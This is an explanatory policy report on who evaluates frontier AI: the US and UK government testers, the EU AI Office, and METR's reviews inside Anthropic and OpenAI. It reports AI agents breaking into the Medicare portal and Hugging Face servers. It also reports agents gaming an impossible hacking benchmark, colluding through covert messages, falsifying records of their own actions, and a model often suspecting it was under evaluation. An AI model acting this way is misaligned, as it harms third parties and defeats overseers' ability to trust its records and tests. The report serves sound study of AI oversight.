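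An informal arrangement is worrying partly because it leaves little trace. When the Pentagon wanted OTA to withdraw Ashton Carter's paper, it had to write to an agency of Congress. CAISI's acting director works for the same administration as the White House staff, and a phone call asking for a softer conclusion might leave no record.

Companies have little reason to object to such an arrangement if it leads to milder reports, yet OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A large developer may prefer a competent federal tester to a weak one whose approval nobody trusts. In September, Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they do.

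### The argument for secrecy

Secret tests have advantages. A detailed test of hacking ability may describe methods a criminal could use, and the best tests may draw on classified knowledge of how real attacks work. Developers may also share more about an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep it confidential. Publishing the questions can spoil a test, because a model may learn the answers during training. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests that no model has seen.

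These reasons justify hiding the test questions much better than they justify hiding the results. A government can publish what it tested, under what conditions and how often the model succeeded without printing a working attack. It can also use coordinated disclosure when a company still has a flaw to repair. A policy of publishing nothing needs a further justification, such as the risk that a rival could learn even from a score which American models were worth stealing.

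The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the lack of any outside check. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model escapes review, and if it is too low, the government wastes time on harmless ones.

The federation proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, and it does not ask the government to publish the tests. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies' money. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and nobody can now tell who deserves it.

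The proposal would make technical errors easier to catch but would do less about political pressure, because these centres depend on government contracts, many of them from the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. They would be in roughly the position of the weapons laboratories in the missile-defence debate, which had the access and expertise to correct a calculation but also worked for one of the parties. The Congressional Research Service adds that keeping everything inside government has a practical drawback, because a central store of sensitive details about models would attract spies.

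### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce that began work in 2023 with £100 million. It recruited researchers from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Its annual budget is about $80 million, according to the Associated Press story.

The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, four months before the American institute dropped "Safety" from its own. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the British institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI. On the same day, the government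 announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

Two governments of different parties narrowed their institutes' work within a few months of each other. NIST had already fallen behind outside auditors on bias when it tested face-recognition software, and neither institute is now well placed to notice that kind of harm.

The British institute has no legal right to test a model and cannot stop a release. An article by the think tank CEPA lists recent access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary answer of 3 December, that the institute "maintains strong relationships" with developers and still tests the most capable models before deployment.

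The relationships have produced results. CEPA reports that the institute has tested more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. In April 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it published an evaluation within a week. CEPA's article is enthusiastic, and its author held a fellowship named after Google, but the GPT-5 weaknesses are a good example of harm that a tester can prevent without the power to compel companies. OpenAI had the same interest as the institute in fixing them before release.

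Cooperation works less well when the two sides disagree. The institute cannot insist on a longer test, for example, if a company is rushing to beat a competitor. If the institute found that a model should not be released at all, complying would cost the company far more than a dozen repairs, and the institute could only try to persuade the company or warn ministers.

### Two British results

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on tests of two OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can study attacks without harming anyone. This one imitated a company's network, and its designers had strengthened the defences and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own.

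Both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April. The institute concluded that the new result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

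Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack on such a company. The testers ran the models with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do in favourable conditions, but not how often an ordinary customer could get the same help or how a competent security team would have fared.

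Readers know about the setup error because the institute disclosed it. If an American agency had run the same test in secret, it could have reached the same conclusion, but a hospital's security manager would not have learned that such attacks had become possible and cheap, and outside researchers could not have argued about how much the extra access mattered. The test also shows the value of good relations with developers, since an outsider using the public version of a model cannot simply switch off its safeguards.

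The second result, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concerns alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it might have behaved the same way regardless. But if it does behave better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour there is poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way by programming its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them, though an AI model could behave this way without anyone having planned it.

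Neither official status nor independence solves this problem. A government tester and a non-profit would both have to build more convincing tests or study how the model behaves in real use, which would require records that the developer holds.

### How much depends on the government in charge

The American tester's silence about its results is partly its government's choice. Britain's institute is also part of the state and works on the same dangerous subjects, yet it publishes the conditions, costs and errors of its tests and lets anyone use its testing software, Inspect. Government testers therefore need not keep their results secret, be short of money or change directors often.

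Ministers could still silence the British institute much as the Trump administration has silenced the American one. Its staff are civil servants in a government department, and the change of remit in 2025 showed how quickly politicians can redirect them. Britain also risks fairly little by being open at present, since most of the models the institute tests belong to American companies. A finding that embarrassed the British government, perhaps about a system ministers had bought for the health service, would better test the institute's independence.

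Britain's AI advisers and the companies' staff also come from a small circle. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, the MP Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and helped to organise the Bletchley summit. The complaint was about ARIA rather than the institute, but this kind of overlap between overseers and companies can lead to capture.

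Both governments have chosen not to give their testers a legal right to test. China's regulator has such a right, and so does the European Union, in a very different form.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

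The office can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access, even to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined simply for refusing access. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which gives outsiders a way to reach a body that can compel companies to act.

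It is unclear whether the office has used these powers against any developer. The powers were only four months old in December 2026, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also lets the office begin with a "structured dialogue" and protects companies' confidential information, so the office could be pressing a company hard without the public knowing. A developer may also behave better just because the office could act, which would be hard to detect from outside.

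The Act is also limited because it mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent caused trouble on the other side of the world during such work.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics about the scheme on a website. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into that website while researching medical spending.

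The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way, without a password, to make the Medicare site's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

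OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor. But nobody had told the agent to break in, and an agent that treats access controls as obstacles to its research could do much more damage on another server. The agent also reached three other Australian government systems in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*.

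### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency |
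| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now been told |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | News of the breach is public |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity. It began the review, which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", after the Hugging Face break-in in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to give the Australians a full account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared early findings sooner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September, but Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

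Sending the message to a public inbox made matters worse. Security researchers use such addresses to report ordinary flaws, and the agency treated the message as one more tip to check. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency took 12 days to ask for details. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

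The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass the report to the prime minister's office. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days, but it would not have made OpenAI check its records any earlier. The agency did not notice the break-in on its own server at any point in the 92 days.

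OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response to it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

### The reporting duties that existed

Australia already had several laws on reporting cyber incidents, but they were written for the organisations attacked. Its privacy law requires organisations that hold personal information to report breaches likely to cause serious harm, and operators of critical infrastructure must report serious attacks on their own systems. Neither duty clearly applies to a company whose software carried out the breach, and OpenAI's review had found no sign that the agent saw any personal information.

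Since January 2026, California, where OpenAI is based, has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly. For example, they include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Breaking into a statistics website probably does not qualify. Even if it did, the report would have gone to the state office, and the law does not require California to warn a foreign government.

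The EU's duty has a similar gap. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the type of incident. But the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The report also goes to European authorities. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until January 2027.

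In Britain, Onwurah, an MP, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks and had not told Australia, and Onwurah had no way of knowing about this second case.

All these laws required companies or victims to report harm that was already serious. The Medicare breach was closer to what aviation regulators would call a near miss, an event that does little damage but shows how a bad accident could happen. Near misses are often the most useful events to report because investigators can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

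### Whether outside evaluators knew sooner

There is no sign that any outside evaluator knew about the breach before the Australian government did. The agent was working inside OpenAI on a task unrelated to any outside test, and the evidence was among billions of records that the company itself had not yet searched. A non-profit such as METR could have found the breach only if OpenAI had let it search those records.

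Government testers did no better. Britain's institute and CAISI both had agreements with OpenAI, but these covered access to models, and there is no sign that either body had heard of the breach. Australia has its own AI Safety Institute, which the Attorney-General's Department says has begun testing frontier systems. It learned of a breach of its own government's website nine days after the email arrived.

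The Medicare case, then, supports the simpler account of who could see the danger, in which governments and outsiders both know only what the company discloses. They differed in what they could do afterwards. A senator's request made a minister publish the government's emails, a parliamentary committee questioned an OpenAI executive in public, and the government began planning a law. A non-profit that had received the same email could have done little more than publish it.

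### What Australia plans to do

The government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including those where a model simply behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Another was to explore legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how officials may use information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks, so that victims do not stay silent for fear of punishment.

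The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. This could encourage caution, but it might also discourage the kind of search through old records that uncovered the breach, since a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. The protection for early disclosure would therefore matter a good deal, as would a duty to keep monitoring agents while they work.

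EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no start date. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027. Albanese has promised a regulator that could heavily penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. He did not answer directly when asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

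The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough skilled people to do this work.

The government has published the recommendations but not the review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the review "makes clear" that Australia has very good cyber defences. The public cannot check his claim against the review, and it is too favourable given that a break-in went unnoticed for 12 weeks and a warning about it then went unread for a day and a half.

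## METR at Anthropic and OpenAI: outside evaluators without legal powers

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. It has no legal power to enter a company, demand a document or delay a model. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let its staff work inside the companies and read unpublished internal records.

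METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another Californian non-profit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. According to METR's website, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on pilot risk assessments. It also works with governments, as a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and a technical adviser to the European Union's AI Office.

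METR takes no payment from a company for assessing it, so it lacks one motive for leniency that Stein and colleagues found in auditors who want a developer to hire them again. It does accept free use of the companies' models for its tests and other research. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, although the commitments may cover several years. Money is therefore probably not METR's main constraint, but it can do this kind of work only if a company gives it access.

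### Terms of access

Anthropic first gave METR wide access to internal evidence in a 2025 pilot. The company had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, and interviews with key employees. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, but could not publish the answers.

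METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning, since a model might pursue a bad aim in simple ways without stating it. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge in public whether its redactions were fair. METR compared the full and public versions and found that the redactions were small, were each marked in place, and mostly protected commercial secrets, such as how the company filters training data. Readers could not see the redacted details, but METR had told them that nothing else was missing. METR conceded that its methods would not have worked against a company trying to game the review.

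The terms had changed by October 2026, when METR reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, although the review was harsh. METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

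An unused veto can still affect a review, because reviewers know about it while they write. Readers also cannot count the reviews a company has vetoed. In the same month, six METR staff gained access to Anthropic similar to an employee's.

### The miscounted survey answer

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. AI that could do most of researchers' work might produce dangerous technologies, including more capable AI, faster than people could learn to control them. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about how its staff used the model.

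In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not show it. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could have influenced the replies. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

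Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen no other evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey. The public could not have found the mistake, because Anthropic published only a summary of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR had assessed the redactions in 2025, but this time it did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

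Anthropic agreed to revise the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see its initial objections. Persuasion was enough here, but the correction was easy for Anthropic to accept because it did not change the company's conclusion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible, because the flaw cannot be exploited in the intended way.

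Many agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared software store. They soon worked out how to produce any flag without solving the exercise, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and some looked for clues at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By 11 July they were running their own commands on its servers. Hugging Face cut them off two days later.

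OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could use. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined mostly because they thought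 it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. At least one agent refused because it thought the plan was malicious.

The agents had also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of them looked like small tests, and in the cases METR saw, the tampering was aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people. But investigators rely on these records, so they could have missed more skilful tampering.

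### What six days left out

OpenAI chose the period that the three investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs, or ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and some broke into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Medicare breach of 19 June also fell outside the period. OpenAI had recorded that breach internally two weeks before METR published, but had no reason to mention it in answering the seven questions.

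OpenAI gave METR more data when asked. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps in this sample, OpenAI invited the team back and eventually provided another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR estimated that it then had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. If the investigators had left after the two days originally planned, they would have based their report on the company's first selection.

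Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too long for three people to read, so the team had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described a plainly deceptive act as harmless. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have caught them.

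OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the version METR gave it. METR wrote that it had marked the important cuts in the text. It also admitted worrying that companies might be discouraged from inviting investigators in future, and said this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission makes METR's honesty more credible, but readers can't be sure which passages it softened.

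OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company still had not disclosed some things. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that the METR and Redwood assessment had informed its analysis. METR had not seen that report before publication or checked its claims.

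A commenter on the copy of METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. The board, which investigates air crashes, can compel companies to hand over evidence, and its major investigations usually take a year or more. METR had made a milder proposal the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

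### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's longest investigation of the year was at Anthropic, where it tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development. The work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

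The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR divided the rate at which the best scores had risen since October 2025 by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, if the best score rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, the ratio would be 1.9.

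| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores that include other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less finely tuned to tests than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration, but was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. The overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined, so it does not show that Anthropic's models are getting better at everything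 twice as fast.

An outsider with only public data would have had a weaker case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the scores of released models could be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make this reading much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team therefore had less reason to accept a welcome answer uncritically than the physicists who overestimated the number of satellites needed for missile defence.

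### The public and private versions

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

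The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

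Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review but allowed METR to describe this discrepancy. A company with a right to redact therefore does not always suppress embarrassing findings. However, a company preparing to sell shares may not mind a finding that its products are improving quickly.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

The redactions were much heavier in the main assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence it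 could and could not discuss, but some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it. According to Mowshowitz, the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power, that might slow progress.

The public can therefore examine the argument from test scores, but not most of the evidence that convinced METR. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other specialists might have interpreted it differently.

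In the missile-defence dispute, the Union of Concerned Scientists revised its satellite count after critics attacked it, and legislators could read the full classified study even though the Pentagon had cut the public version. At Anthropic, only METR's team and the company's own staff are known to have seen the full evidence. They agree on the main point, but Anthropic's agreement is weak confirmation because METR was checking Anthropic.

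News reports also tend to repeat headline figures without their caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported at the start of its online summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. The summary did not mention that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks.

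Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious. If AI research is already speeding up dangerously, publishing the methods responsible could help every other developer speed up too. But this is a better argument for limiting who sees the evidence than for showing it only to METR.

### The letters from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland. Byrne asked for METR's complete report by 4 December or an explanation of each cut, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

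White refused on the day of the deadline, in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She did not explain each cut, but said that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, describing this as a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

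Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from showing them to a committee in confidence. He also thought White's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The second request is harder to refuse, because White's main reason for withholding the material was the harm that would follow if competitors learned of it. Anthropic could still reply that a committee might leak the data, or that its members lack the expertise to interpret it. Commons committees can formally demand papers but have few practical ways to enforce the demand, especially against a company based abroad.

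The US Congress has more effective powers. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require the company to produce its evidence. METR has no such power. But Byrne and Congress needed METR's report to learn that the evidence existed, much as Frances Kelsey learned of thalidomide's effect on the nerves from a doctor's letter.

### METR's independence

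Some critics doubt that METR is independent at all, partly because of its social ties to developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

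METR's main defence is that it takes no payment from the companies it assesses and discloses the free computing, the limits on its access and the redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe its work as independent. METR has also said that the evidence in two of Anthropic's reports was inadequate, which suggests that its ties have not prevented criticism. The influence of shared beliefs is harder to rule out. METR and Anthropic both think AI may soon speed up its own development. Dario Amodei publicly called on companies to "pace the frontier" in September, before METR had finished measuring the acceleration. An evaluator who doubted this danger might have asked different questions.

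METR also does this work with very few people. According to its list of updates, one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it published a similar test at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood. Both tests found previously unknown weaknesses, so even a small team can be useful. But a company with thousands of employees produces far more evidence than two people can check. METR staff have said in the past that companies' willingness to share information limits their work more than a shortage of people does. They have also tried to correct the impression that METR officially oversees the developers and would warn the public of anything alarming.

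Companies have some reason to be careful about what they share. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

The companies can also end or reduce METR's access whenever they like. Britain's AI Security Institute faces the same problem, even though it is a government body. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The institute did later test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. So far, METR has not visibly lost access because of its criticism. Anthropic opened its internal data to METR after the critical review in May, and OpenAI let METR test its monitoring after the Hugging Face report.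 But METR admitted that it had thought about future access while writing that report, so it may have stayed on good terms with the companies partly by restraining its criticism.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

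The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

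The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher whose job includes working with METR could still send it something the company's rules forbid sharing. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to tell whether that happened.

Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with METR. Its investigators at OpenAI could not search the company's systems and had to ask staff for data and for explanations of how they had compiled it. An employee who fears dismissal might answer only the question asked. METR would find this hard to detect, because its formal access would not have changed. A government inspector with a legal right to question staff would also struggle to get them to volunteer information, but could at least require an answer.

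### Harms and companies that METR does not examine

METR concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists three areas of work: measuring dangerous capabilities, testing how well monitoring detects bad behaviour, and assessing risk. None directly addresses everyday harms such as discrimination, bad medical advice, emotional dependence on chatbots or the loss of jobs and skills. Anthropic's sabotage report was similarly narrow and excluded political bias and help for novices making biological weapons. METR's review kept to the same scope.

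Specialising is reasonable for a small organisation. Other researchers study everyday harms, but companies rarely give them comparable access to internal data. METR's donors and the developers both take loss of control seriously, so an evaluator who shares that concern can more easily get funding and an invitation. A group that wanted to spend eleven weeks with a company's records on emotionally dependent users would probably have more trouble getting either. The British and American government testers do not fill this gap, since they have also moved away from work on bias.

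METR also works with few companies. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside a company might run without its permission. The five companies that METR lists as partners in its pilots do not include xAI, which makes Grok, or any Chinese developer. METR can download an open model such as DeepSeek's and test it without asking, but this doesn't show how the company supervises its own agents. Small developers are less likely to have the most capable models, but they may have fewer safety staff and weaker monitoring.

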